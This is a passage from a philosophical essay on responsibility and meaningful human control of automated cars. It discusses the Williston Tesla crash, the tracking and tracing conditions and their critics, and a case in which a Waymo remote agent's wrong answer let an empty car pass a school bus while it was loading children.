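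The reply seems to excuse too much. A man who reads messages at the wheel of an ordinary car is also too distracted to notice a lorry, yet people readily blame him. If inattention removes control, and lack of control removes responsibility, then he isn't responsible either.

In an ordinary car, the work of driving helps to hold a person's attention, and someone who looks away for a few seconds drifts towards the verge, gets a fright and looks up. Partial automation removes both the work and the fright, so inattention no longer corrects itself and becomes the expected result of supervising the car for long enough. The inattention is therefore less the driver's own doing than it would be in an ordinary car, though the difference is one of degree and applies only to a driver whose attention faded because of the task. A driver who switches on the automation in order to read messages is in much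 the same position as an inattentive driver in an ordinary car. Nobody knows which description fits the driver at Williston.

### Control earlier in the trip

If inattention can be a driver's own doing, perhaps we should look for control in what the driver did before the lorry appeared. Responsibility for drunk driving likewise rests on an earlier choice.

The Williston driver was certainly interacting with the car at two moments before the crash. About six minutes before it, he had just been driving the car himself and switched Autosteer on. A little under two minutes before it, he raised the cruising speed. At both moments he was awake and had a range of options. The objector can fairly say that he had control then and could have used it to make sure he would be watching the road when it mattered.

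He probably could not have done so, though, just by resolving to pay attention. If the research on vigilance is right, deciding to stay alert for 37 minutes is a little like deciding not to get tired. He could decide whether to use Autopilot at all, and on which roads. Keeping his hands on the wheel might have helped, although the test-track results suggest that it would not have been enough. He could also have driven the car himself wherever other vehicles might cross his path. It is much easier to defend the claim that he had earlier control over his *use* of the automation than the claim that he had earlier control over his attention.

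That control still depends on information. It is widely known that alcohol makes people drive badly, so a person who drinks before driving knows the risk. In 2016 it was much less widely known that supervising a car makes people worse at supervising it, or that a car that handled motorway traffic well could miss a lorry crossing the road. The manual restricted Autosteer to limited-access highways, but Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB, noted in a separate statement that few owners read their manuals and that US 27A is arguably a highway. He also thought that the name "Autopilot" might lead ordinary drivers to conclude that they need not pay attention. The software classed US 27A as a "preferred" road and allowed speeds of up to 90 miles an hour there.

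If the driver knew the system's limits and ignored them, he had control earlier in the trip and used it badly. If he didn't know them, he was better placed earlier in the trip than in the last ten seconds, but still fell short of what the first premise requires. By this reasoning, drivers also have less of an excuse as time passes, because an owner in 2026 who has read about a decade of such crashes can foresee much more than this driver could.

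Tesla had also made choices before the crash. It had decided that, above 45 miles an hour, drivers could have their hands off the wheel for one to five minutes before the first warning. European regulators were then moving towards a rule of 15 seconds. In September 2016 Tesla shortened the interval at those speeds to two or three minutes, depending on whether there was a vehicle in front, and began to lock drivers out of Autosteer for up to an hour after three warnings. But drivers could still switch Autopilot on wherever the lane markings were good enough. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* records that on 1 March 2019, at Delray Beach in Florida, another Tesla hit a lorry's trailer with Autopilot engaged, killing the Tesla's 50-year-old driver. Whether or not he knew about the first crash, Tesla did, because it had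 supplied the data for the investigation.

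## Meaningful human control: the tracking and tracing conditions

After the Williston crash, Tesla knew that its automation could miss a lorry crossing the road, but its customers had the job of noticing such lorries. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, dividing the knowledge and the job in this way can leave a car outside meaningful human control, even if the car works as designed and the customer has agreed to the job. They derive the account from a theory of ordinary human action.

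### Guidance control

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published the theory in 1998. They are compatibilists, who think people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions are caused by their brains, upbringing and circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not take sides in the general debate about free will, but a compatibilist theory suits their purpose. If responsibility depended on a special human power to escape causation, handing a decision to a machine might immediately remove responsibility. Compatibilists look instead at how a decision comes about, and part of that process could take place in a machine.

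On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a person is responsible for an action only if they have *guidance control* over it. This requires, first, that the mechanism leading to the action, meaning the process by which the person decides, respond to reasons. It must be able to recognise strong reasons for or against acting and move the person accordingly. Veluwenkamp (2022) summarises the standard as recognising the relevant reasons in many circumstances and acting on them in some. Acting on them in some circumstances is enough because a person who knowingly does wrong is still responsible, provided that the same process would have stopped them in some other circumstances.

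An agoraphobic person may see somebody in the street whom they could safely rescue, recognise that they ought to help, and still be unable to leave the house. Their phobia prevents them from acting on that reason, so they lack guidance control. Kenneth Parks, the sleepwalking driver, presumably lacked it too, because the process that steered his car would not have stopped in response to the fact that he was about to kill someone.

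The theory also requires the mechanism to be the agent's own. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which means seeing, on the basis of evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for this. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result because they knowingly chose a random way of deciding. A victim of brainwashing may make decisions that respond very well to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's.

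### From a mind to a car

Fischer and Ravizza were mainly thinking of processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory, drawing on philosophers who hold that human thought and decision are not confined to the brain. If these philosophers are right, an automated car can be part of the mechanism through which people act, and the two conditions apply to the whole mechanism, including the people, the software and the road. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the extended conditions *tracking* (responsiveness to reasons) and *tracing* (ownership).

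The account probably doesn't need the questionable claim that a car somebody bought last week is part of their mind, since people clearly use cars to carry out their purposes and choose to rely on them. But if the car is only a means, the extended theory rests on an analogy with individual responsibility, and not all the support for the original theory automatically applies to it.

### Tracking: what the car would have done

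Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge to explain what responding to something involves. Suppose a tennis fan is watching a Wimbledon final in which Federer is about to beat Nadal. She goes to make coffee, comes back to see Federer serving for the match, switches off and concludes that he has won. But rain stopped play while she was in the kitchen, and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. Play later resumes and Federer wins. Her belief is true and she has good grounds for it, but she does not *know* that he has won, because she would have believed it even if he had lost.

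Nozick therefore requires a belief to follow the facts. If it were false, the person would not hold it, and if it were true, they would. Applied to the behaviour of a car that approaches a crossing, the requirement becomes a pair of conditionals:

1. If a pedestrian had been there, the car would have yielded.
2. If nobody had been there, the car would not have braked.

These are *subjunctive* conditionals, which concern what would happen in situations that may never arise. In elementary logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. On an empty road, "if there is a pedestrian, the car yields" is true even of a car with no sensors. The subjunctive "if there were a pedestrian, the car would yield" is false of that car, because it would drive straight on.

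Tracking requires both conditionals, because a car that stopped at every crossing would satisfy the first and a car that never braked would satisfy the second. Automation that brakes for no reason fails the second. The Tesla at Williston failed the first, though the obstacle was a lorry rather than a pedestrian. A clean safety record doesn't establish either conditional, because the car may by luck not have met the situations in which it would fail.

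Tracking also requires the system to respond to people's reasons, not only to the facts, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed in a morally relevant way. If a road authority decided that cars should stop for people waiting at the kerb as well as for those already crossing, a car under meaningful human control would start to do so, perhaps after a software update. It would still yield if its passenger were in a hurry, because being late is not a relevant reason to endanger a pedestrian.

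Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that a system be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the relevant human moral reasons in the circumstances, however many layers of software and devices separate people from the system's effects. Engineers have begun to look for ways to demonstrate this responsiveness. *CARE-Drive* (2026) offers a framework for checking whether the decisions of vision-language models, which process images and text, respond systematically to human reasons that the tester makes explicit.

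No car would satisfy the conditionals in every imaginable situation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not exclude machine-learning systems, which are probabilistic, but accept that people may have to set a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system must respond.

The conditionals also apply to the driving system as a whole, so the vehicle need not satisfy them by itself. A vehicle that cannot deal safely with pedestrians fails the first conditional on its own, but it may still be under meaningful human control if it runs in a separate lane, behind a barrier that would keep out anyone who wanted to cross. Control then depends on how good the barrier is. If a child can climb over it, the driving system does not track pedestrians.

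### Wolves, huskies and snow

A system can give good results and still track the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier described by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2016. The classifier learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, and it sorted new pictures correctly. But it was relying on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs and not in the husky ones. It would have labelled a husky in a snowy field as a wolf. To track wolves, it would have to tell them from huskies when both appear against the same varied backgrounds.

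A car that learns to recognise pedestrians from pictures in which nearly all of them are on zebra crossings might come to rely on the stripes. It would yield to everybody in tests at marked crossings, and its makers could report a perfect score, but it might fail to yield to a man stepping out between parked vans. Testing it at more zebra crossings would not reveal the problem. The makers would have to separate pedestrians from stripes by also testing the car with people away from crossings and with empty crossings.

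Whether a device tracks something can also depend on who is using it. A cockpit fuel gauge that always reads 10 per cent too high tracks the fuel level for a crew who know about the error, but not for a new crew who don't. Likewise, an engineer may know that a car's lane display doesn't show crossing traffic, while a new owner may take the same display as a sign that the car detects everything. Whether a system is controllable therefore depends partly on what its user knows.

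### Tracing: responsibility that reaches back

Suppose a woman drinks heavily at a party, drives home and hits a cyclist. By then she is too drunk to have guidance control, but philosophers say her responsibility *traces* back to her choice to start drinking, when she was sober and knew she would be driving. If she had drunk only tea that another guest had secretly drugged, the responsibility would trace back to that guest, not to her.

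In the standard example, the drinker and the driver are the same person, but automation divides the work among many people and machines. Van den Hoven had already considered how this affects airline pilots, whose aircraft carry systems that steer them away from collisions. In a split-second emergency, the default policy is to defer to the system, although the pilot can override it. He argues that pilots should check beforehand, or have someone else check, that their equipment will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have checked but didn't may be responsible for a collision they could no longer prevent.

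Pilots can't inspect everything, so they have to trust engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If one of them did their job badly, responsibility may trace back to that person instead of the pilot. Designers also have a duty not to make the pilot's checks impossible or unduly difficult. Car owners have much less training than pilots, and nobody inspects the software for them before each trip, so presumably even more of the responsibility falls on the people who build and approve the car.

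The tracing condition generalises from these cases. It requires at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who meets both of the following requirements:

1. They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
2. They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold those effects against them because of their role.

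The drunk driver met both requirements at the party, because she knew what drinking would do to her driving and that people would rightly blame her for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the condition to ensure that there are people able and motivated to prevent the harm, as well as somebody to blame for it.

### When one person knows and another answers

Different people can each satisfy one of the two requirements without anyone satisfying both. In the military version, programmers know the limits of a weapon but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the important decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training or experience. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even though nobody intends to misuse it.

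*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) describes the same split for cars that people can either drive or leave to the automation. The manufacturer knows the limits of the automation, and perhaps those of the drivers who supervise it, but uses its terms and conditions to shift responsibility for accidents to the drivers. The driver knows this but badly overestimates what the car can do, or their own ability to take back control in time.

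A preventable crash can happen when one person in the driving system has the knowledge and another has the responsibility. An engineer who knows that the automation misses crossing lorries has little incentive to fix this if the contract makes the driver responsible for avoiding them. The driver, whose life and licence are at risk, has a strong incentive to act but doesn't know that they need to. The resulting crash might have been prevented if the engineer had had the driver's incentive or the driver had had the engineer's knowledge. Afterwards, the driver can say that nobody told them, and the manufacturer can say that the driver agreed to watch the road. The result is a responsibility gap, of which there are several kinds.

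Deciding by contract who pays doesn't give anyone the understanding that tracing requires. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) makes a similar point about the fatal Uber crash in Arizona. Arbitrarily designating the safety driver or a software engineer as responsible would not have achieved tracing. The designated person would also have needed suitable training and a car that made it technically feasible to act on their responsibility.

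The tracing condition, as defined, asks only that people be "in a position to understand", but the military example applies a stricter test. After Williston, Tesla's engineers were surely in a position to understand both that their automation could miss a lorry and that people would hold this against them. Read literally, the condition was satisfied and there was no split. Nothing suggests that the programmers in the military example were *unable* to understand their responsibility either, yet they fail the condition because they don't feel responsible.

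The looser test, which requires only the ability to understand, seems better for deciding whom to blame. If actual understanding were required, a manufacturer could avoid responsibility by convincing itself that its customers carry all of it. The stricter test, which does require actual understanding, seems better for judging whether anybody is likely to prevent the next crash, because almost any competent manufacturer would pass the looser one, whether or not anybody there is trying to prevent accidents.

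Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also allow a group, rather than one person, to have both the knowledge and the responsibility. This is realistic, since no single engineer understands a whole car. However, knowledge and responsibility can then be separated again inside a company, where a test team may know about a fault that the executives who answer for the car don't know about. Assigning both to a group only helps if what its members know reaches somebody who can change the design or withdraw the feature.

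### What the account leaves open

The definition of tracking doesn't specify whose reasons count, except that they must be human. A car may therefore be under meaningful human control even if it sometimes ignores the person inside, as long as it responds sufficiently to the relevant reasons of designers, legislators or others. For cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that the system must always follow the traffic rules set by the public authority, and sometimes also the unwritten conventions of road users, but need not follow an individual driver's peculiar interpretation of either. This is a reasonable start, but it doesn't cover conflicts, such as when a car can pass a fallen tree only by crossing a solid white line. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later arranged reasons on a scale according to how closely they bear on a manoeuvre, but accepted that people may reasonably disagree about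 which ones a car should track.

The account also lacks a standard for how much responsiveness is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect the required level to vary by context. For example, a robot in a hospital should respond more to signs of distress than one in a shop. Presumably a car should also respond more readily to children outside a school than on a motorway, where children are rare. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can satisfy to a greater or lesser extent, which makes it possible to compare and even score designs. However, this doesn't establish how high a car must score to be safe enough to sell.

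Kozlovski points out a similar vagueness in the tracing condition. To "understand the capabilities" of a system could mean knowing how it typically behaves or having expert knowledge of how it works inside. The vagueness is intentional, because the framework is meant to suit many kinds of technology. Expert knowledge is plainly too much to require of a supervising driver, but knowing how the system typically behaves may not be enough. After a year of faultless trips, a driver knows that very well but still knows little about when the automation will fail, which is what they need to know.

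The tracking and tracing conditions do not determine how much responsibility each person has. Someone who satisfies the tracing condition is a suitable person to hold responsible, but several people may satisfy it to different degrees, and dividing the blame among a driver, an engineer and a regulator takes further moral and legal argument. The people whose reasons the car tracks may not satisfy the tracing condition. For example, a legislator's reasons may shape how every car behaves at a junction even if the legislator does not know how the cars work.

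### Control in the service of bad ends

A system under meaningful human control can still be used to do wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. The weapon's behavior responds to her reasons, and she understands both what it can do and her own responsibility. They conclude that the weapon satisfies both the tracking and tracing conditions and that she is clearly culpable. This seems right, because denying that she had control would give her an excuse.

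Suppose a delivery firm sets its automated vans to speed through residential streets because the fines cost less than the delays. The vans respond reliably to the managers' wish for quick deliveries, and the managers know exactly what they have ordered. They could not credibly claim to have lost control of the vans.

But traffic rules are among the reasons an automated car is supposed to track, and these vans don't follow them. By that standard, the vans fail the tracking condition, and the managers have lost meaningful control of them by ordering them to break the law. The two cases use "relevant reasons" differently. The commander's weapon meets the condition because it responds to reasons she actually has, even though they are bad. The vans fail it because they don't respond to reasons the managers ought to have.

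### Reasons that move people and reasons that count

Veluwenkamp argues that this ambiguity is present throughout the literature on meaningful human control. He distinguishes *motivating* reasons, the reasons for which people act, from *normative* reasons, facts that count in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry, this belief and desire make up her motivating reason. If it isn't going to rain, she has no corresponding normative reason. People can also be mistaken about what matters. For example, a driver might see a cyclist clearly but not regard the cyclist's fear as a reason to leave more room.

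Writers on automated vehicles usually describe tracking in terms of intentions, plans and goals, which are closer to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake, and his argument draws on Fischer and Ravizza. A drug addict with an irresistible craving acts on a motivating reason, since she wants the drug and believes that taking it will satisfy her. If control only required responding to motivating reasons, she would have control, but she lacks it because she can't act on the good reasons she has to stop. So if tracking gets its plausibility from theories like Fischer and Ravizza's, tracking must be about normative reasons too.

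The argument is persuasive, but it makes less practical difference to cars than it first appears. Many driver errors are errors of fact, such as pulling out to overtake in the mistaken belief that the road is clear. The account already requires a car to respond to the facts, so the car should stay in its lane whichever kind of reason it tracks. The interpretations differ when drivers know the facts but have the wrong priorities. In those cases, a car that tracked only motivating reasons would count as perfectly controlled even if it helped an aggressive driver frighten cyclists.

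Kozlovski objects that normative reasons can also give the wrong result. Suppose a gambling addict tells his automated car to take him to a casino, where he intends to gamble away his child's college fund. He has strong normative reasons not to go, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. One remedy is a *moral operational design domain*, which Siebert and colleagues proposed in 2022. An ordinary operational design domain limits the conditions in which the automation works, while a moral one would limit the reasons it has to take into account. For example, the designers could exclude a passenger's purpose in choosing a destination.

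Veluwenkamp could also reply that the passenger's request is itself a normative reason. Adults are generally entitled to decide where they go, which is a reason to take them there even when the trip is unwise. A normative reason for the gambler to stay at home isn't necessarily a reason for his car to keep him there.

The commander is a harder case for Veluwenkamp, because her weapon does not respond to the normative reasons against the attack. The best answer is probably to count her as part of the system, as the account already does, and apply Fischer and Ravizza's lenient standard to the whole. She could recognise that the attack was unlawful, and she would have called it off in some circumstances, such as if a court martial had been likely. The commander and weapon together were therefore able to respond to the right reasons, even though they didn't. The same is true of the delivery firm,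 whose managers could restore the speed limit whenever they chose. But this standard is only good for assigning blame, because people who live on the street need the vans to respect the speed limit consistently, not just in some circumstances.

Engineers have not generally adopted the distinction. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), which evaluates how people share control with partial automation, still requires the system to track "the reasons of relevant humans", a phrase that fits either interpretation.

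### If the reasons belong to everyone

Veluwenkamp's conclusion leads to a second problem. Some normative reasons are *agent-relative*, meaning they depend on who has them. If I should visit a woman in hospital because she is my mother, a stranger doesn't share that reason. Other reasons are *agent-neutral*. If braking would save a cyclist's life, the driver, the engineer, a remote assistant and everyone else have the same reason to want the car to brake. Classical utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

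If they are right, we can't tell whose reason a car is tracking from the fact that it tracks that reason, so tracking can't help to identify who is responsible for the car. Yet several defenders of the account use tracking for this purpose. In a 2018 paper on lorries in convoy, for example, Calvert and three colleagues hold drivers fully responsible to the extent that the vehicle fully responds to their intentions. Veluwenkamp concludes that their version of the account is incompatible with a widely held family of moral theories.

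He sees three possible responses. Defenders could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would commit them to one side of an old dispute in ethics. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but would then lose the support of theories like Fischer and Ravizza's. Or they could stop using tracking to assign responsibility and rely only on tracing, which he prefers.

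This last option requires very little change to the original account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately left open whose reasons a system should track, and the requirement for a responsible person always came from the tracing condition. The stronger claim about drivers' intentions is also doubtful. The Tesla at Williston kept exactly to the speed its driver had chosen, but this hardly makes him fully responsible for its failure to detect the lorry.

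However, if tracking only requires the car to respond to good reasons, no matter whose they are, then it tests whether the car behaves well without requiring that a human control it. The requirement of human control then has to come entirely from tracing, the vaguer of the two conditions.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, try to keep the link between tracking and responsibility. They discuss AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own, and their main example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. They accept that tracking is about normative reasons but argue that many of these come from a person's role. Even if everyone has some reason to want students to get good supervision, the research leader has a particular reason to make time for certain students because she is their supervisor. When the agent tracks that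 reason, we can say whose reason it is.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their solution restricts the account to cases where somebody occupies a suitable role. This may not exclude many cases on the road, because many of the people and organisations involved in traffic have such roles. A manufacturer, unlike a passer-by, has reason to warn its customers about a defect, and a road authority has its own reasons to keep a junction safe. A passenger asleep in a driverless taxi has very few such reasons, which fits the intuition that they aren't responsible for its driving.

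However, roles can be unfair. A manufacturer that names its customer the "supervisor" in the terms and conditions creates a role that comes with reasons, including a reason to watch for lorries every second of a long drive. If the car tracks the reasons of whoever occupies that role, the customer seems to be responsible again, although they may be unable to do what the role demands. The role-based reply therefore works only if the person in the role also satisfies the tracing condition, so it supplements Veluwenkamp's preferred solution but can't replace it.

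### When reasons do not settle the matter

Kozlovski's main criticism applies even if everyone agrees on whose reasons count and what kind of reasons they are. Sometimes the reasons for two options make neither one better, but don't make them equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. There is no common unit for comparing the two lives, and more information or computing power wouldn't produce one. Kozlovski thinks such cases are common, and that a system that gave every reason a numerical weight would treat the reasons as more precise than they are.

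A car might have to choose between a quick route past a row of houses and a slower one on a main road. The quick route disturbs residents, while the slow one makes the passengers late and uses more fuel. If both routes are acceptable, the car arguably satisfies the tracking condition by taking either, so the condition doesn't always require a single best action. It can still rule out some options, such as driving along the pavement.

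This reply works less well for tracing, because a resident may want to know why the traffic comes past her house. Kozlovski imagines a meal-planning program that recommends a banana over a pear because bananas are creamy. That is a reason to eat a banana, but it doesn't explain why the program didn't recommend the pear, which had its own merits. Similarly, "it was quicker" is true of the route past the houses, but it doesn't explain why speed mattered more than quiet. Kozlovski leaves the solution to future research. For cars, the obvious candidate is for a person or public body to decide in advance how to treat such cases, make the decision known and answer for it.

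## Control without operating the vehicle

In his 2016 white paper, Santoni de Sio says that meaningful control need not be direct, so people can have it without directing every aspect of a system's operation. On his account, a public body that decides in advance how cars should choose their routes may help to control the cars without driving them.

He compares this with what the philosopher Andy Clark calls *ecological control*, a kind of control from the top that "does not micro-manage every detail" and leaves much of the work to other processes. Clark thinks people control their own actions in this way. Someone who picks up a cup chooses the cup but leaves the finger muscles to processes she is unaware of, and she would probably spill the coffee if she tried to direct each muscle. Clark holds that people also pass tasks to external tools. Santoni de Sio extends the idea to automated vehicles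 with a formula:

*A person A can control what an automated part S does, provided that S belongs to a larger system Y whose general working is guided by A's moral and practical reasons.*

In particular, the division of tasks within Y must allow Y to respond to A's relevant aims. Suppose A is a town's transport planner, S is the automation in a small shuttle bus, and Y is the shuttle together with its track, its stops and the rules for using it. The planner wants people to reach the station without anyone getting hurt. One day the shuttle brakes for a dog. She never learns of it, but she chose the shuttle's speed and route with such events in mind, so the braking is under her control according to this formula.

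The formula is written for a single person, so the comparison with the body is a little too simple. Unlike a hand, which normally serves one owner, a taxi serves a passenger, a company and a city, and they may want different things from it. To apply the formula to traffic, we need some way to rank their reasons.

### Reasons near to a manoeuvre and far from it

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order reasons by how closely those reasons bear on what the vehicle does. They take the idea from the philosophy of action. Elizabeth Anscombe observed in 1957 that an intention can coincide with an action, accompany it as a further aim, or exist before the person has done anything. Michael Bratman later described how plans coordinate a person's more immediate intentions, and Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms can coordinate them in a similar way. Donald Davidson's "accordion effect" is that we can describe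 the same action narrowly or broadly. Turning the wheel and going home can be the same action, and each description gives a reason why the car moved to the right.

*Proximal* reasons are the ones close to the manoeuvre, and *distal* reasons are further away. The scale is continuous, but particular kinds of people typically hold the reasons in each part of it:

| Kind of reason, from proximal to distal | Example | Who typically holds it |
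|---|---|---|
| Immediate intention | Brake now | Driver |
| Plan for the trip | Be home by eight | Driver or passenger |
| Design aim | Keep a longer gap in rain | Manufacturer's engineers |
| Rule | Do not exceed 100 km/h | Legislators, road authority |
| Value | People should not die on the road | Society |

Distal reasons usually operate over longer periods and are more complex, since they break down into simpler intentions. They also leave more details undecided. For example, a train passenger who wants to be in Rotterdam by nine has no intention about when the train should brake. The scale depends only on the order of the reasons, not on how long the vehicle takes to respond, so the signal delay to a Mars rover does not affect it. Unlike Michon's levels of driving, the scale covers many people's reasons.

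Being close on this scale does not require a strong causal influence. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, explain that closeness also depends on how directly a reason explains the behaviour. A designer may have very little causal connection to a particular swerve and still have the reason that explains it. This is convenient for the theory, but it is also the easiest point for critics to attack.

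### A driver who wants to speed home

To illustrate how engineers might use the scale, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose two rules for an automated car:

1. Rule out any reason that conflicts with a more distal one, and allow all the others.
2. Respond to the most proximal reason that the first rule allows.

Suppose a man is driving home on a motorway with a limit of 100 km/h. He wants to be back by eight for a football match, so he presses the accelerator to reach 140 and pass a van doing 90. The first rule excludes his intention to go at 140 because it conflicts with the speed limit. His intention to pass the van doesn't conflict with anything, because he can do that at 100. It is now the most proximal reason left, so under the second rule the car overtakes at 100. If he cannot be home by eight at that speed, his plan to see the start of the match is also dropped, but his plan to go home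 remains.

The man can still choose his lane and destination, but he must travel 40 km/h slower. He has less direct control than he would in an ordinary car. However, the car now responds to the road authority's reasons and probably to his own wish to survive the trip.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give two examples. Lucy distrusts automation and drives herself home through thick fog. Her car lets her, until it swerves gently around a wreck she hasn't seen. John reaches the same accident and tries to drive past because he is tired. His car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest and help. Lucy would surely be grateful. John's case is much less comfortable, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not necessarily recommending such cars. The two rules favour safety and the law over individual freedom, and a different procedure could give drivers' immediate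 wishes more weight.

The first rule also has a problem when obeying a traffic law would defeat the law's purpose. If a child runs into the road and the car can avoid her only by crossing a solid white line, the intention to swerve conflicts with a more distal reason, the ban on crossing the line. The first rule, read literally, therefore forbids the swerve, even though the ban exists to protect life. One solution is to start with the most distal reason and discard any reason that conflicts with a more distal one. This discards the ban, which conflicts with protecting life, so the car may swerve.

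But something in the driving system must recognise that the ban has become pointless, and it may have only a second to do so. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply to such worries that people and well-designed roads can supply the understanding a vehicle lacks. That works for speed limits, which engineers can build into the car beforehand. It doesn't help much with the child, unless the engineers foresaw this sort of emergency.

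Mecacci and colleagues' later work on zebra crossings ranks groups of people instead. Pedestrians and cyclists come first, then the people in vehicles, the manufacturers and the road authority. The car serves the first group in this order whose reasons are compatible with those of all the groups after it. When a pedestrian crosses lawfully, the car stops, and a passenger in a hurry cannot override it. If somebody stands on the crossing just to hold up traffic, they lose priority, and the people in the car may decide to honk or steer carefully around them. The car still won't hit the person, because the road authority's concern for safety applies throughout.

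Pedestrians and drivers are about equally close to the car's behaviour. Mecacci and colleagues put pedestrians first because they are more vulnerable, and acknowledge that this ranking is a moral decision rather than a measurement of proximity. The scale can show whose reasons conflict, but someone still has to decide whose should take priority.

### More automation, more human control

Lucy's car drove itself for a few seconds against her immediate intention to go straight on, but this served her plan to get home safely. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude from such cases that more automation can increase meaningful human control, as long as it makes the driving system respond better to the relevant human reasons. Automation that only let a taxi company fit in more trips would not meet this condition.

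Separate lanes can have the same effect without improving the vehicle, because the road layout then contributes to tracking. The burden of this form of control falls largely on people who never chose to use automated vehicles. Mecacci and colleagues cite the European Commission's expert group, which held that automated vehicles should adapt to vulnerable road users instead of expecting those users to adapt to new dangers. A lane that forces cyclists into a long detour may be unfair even if it improves tracking.

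A car that people cannot drive may also give them more freedom. Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, distinguish deciding for oneself how to drive from being free to pursue a good life through travel. They argue that the first favours conditional automation, whereas only full automation can bring important benefits of the second kind. For example, a woman whose eyesight no longer allows her to drive loses nothing by riding in a taxi without pedals, and may be able to visit her sister every week. However, this freedom doesn't give her control over how the taxi behaves around a cyclist. Any meaningful control over that must come mostly from other people.

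### Remote staff who advise but do not steer

Waymo's driverless taxis are a good test of whether those other people really have control, because the company denies that anyone drives them remotely. US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026, and his office published Waymo's reply (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Waymo wrote that its remote agents do not watch a vehicle or group of vehicles. The automation sends a request when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed, and an agent with the right certification answers. The exchange typically takes seconds, and the agent then returns to a general pool to await a request from another car.

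The automation may ask a remote agent whether a passenger has left the car dirty, or for a path around an obstacle. It keeps driving while it waits, resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers, and can reject an agent's advice. It also handles all emergency braking and swerving, for which a remote answer would usually come too late.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put the number of agents on duty worldwide at about 70, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for every 43 cars, which would be far too few for the continuous supervision that Santoni de Sio imagined for driverless pods. In the one exception to Waymo's rule against steering, specially trained agents could move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at fixed angles, but as of February 2026 they had done so only in training. Tesla, by contrast, told Markey that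 its remote staff could drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour.

Waymo's agents therefore have almost no direct control, but they clearly have some influence. When a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, the car braked to a stop by itself. According to the NTSB, a remote agent then called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. Whether such influence helps to put the cars under meaningful control depends on how reliably the whole arrangement responds to the right reasons.

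### A question about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop in this situation. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

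Tracking requires that if a school bus were loading children, the car would stop and stay stopped. The automation stopped the car, but the driving system as a whole failed because a person supplied a false answer. Adding a human to the process therefore made the system *less* responsive to the legislators' reason for the rule, at least on this occasion.

Waymo's safeguard against bad advice did not help in Austin. Five weeks later, the company wrote to Markey that its automation is designed to refuse unsafe suggestions, and gave the example of a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was approaching. That car could detect the cyclist itself, whereas the car in Austin asked about the fact it needed to know to judge the answer. A safeguard that relies on the car's own perception is likely to be weakest when the car most needs advice. Waymo could make the car stay put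 unless two agents agree, although excessive requests for human confirmation also cause problems.

The incident casts doubt on the companies' claim that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argued in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The report's suggestion that a slow connection may have been to blame is less convincing, because Waymo's median delay from its American centres is about 150 milliseconds each way and the car was standing still. The NTSB's preliminary findings did not explain why the agent gave that answer.

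Waymo's engineers had already tried to correct how the cars behaved around school buses. US regulators opened an investigation in October 2025, after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus. The company found a fault that could make its cars slow or stop for a bus and then continue, and updated the software on 17 November. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its cars now handled such situations better than human drivers, and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. In December it filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The Austin school district reported further incidents on 12 and 14 January.

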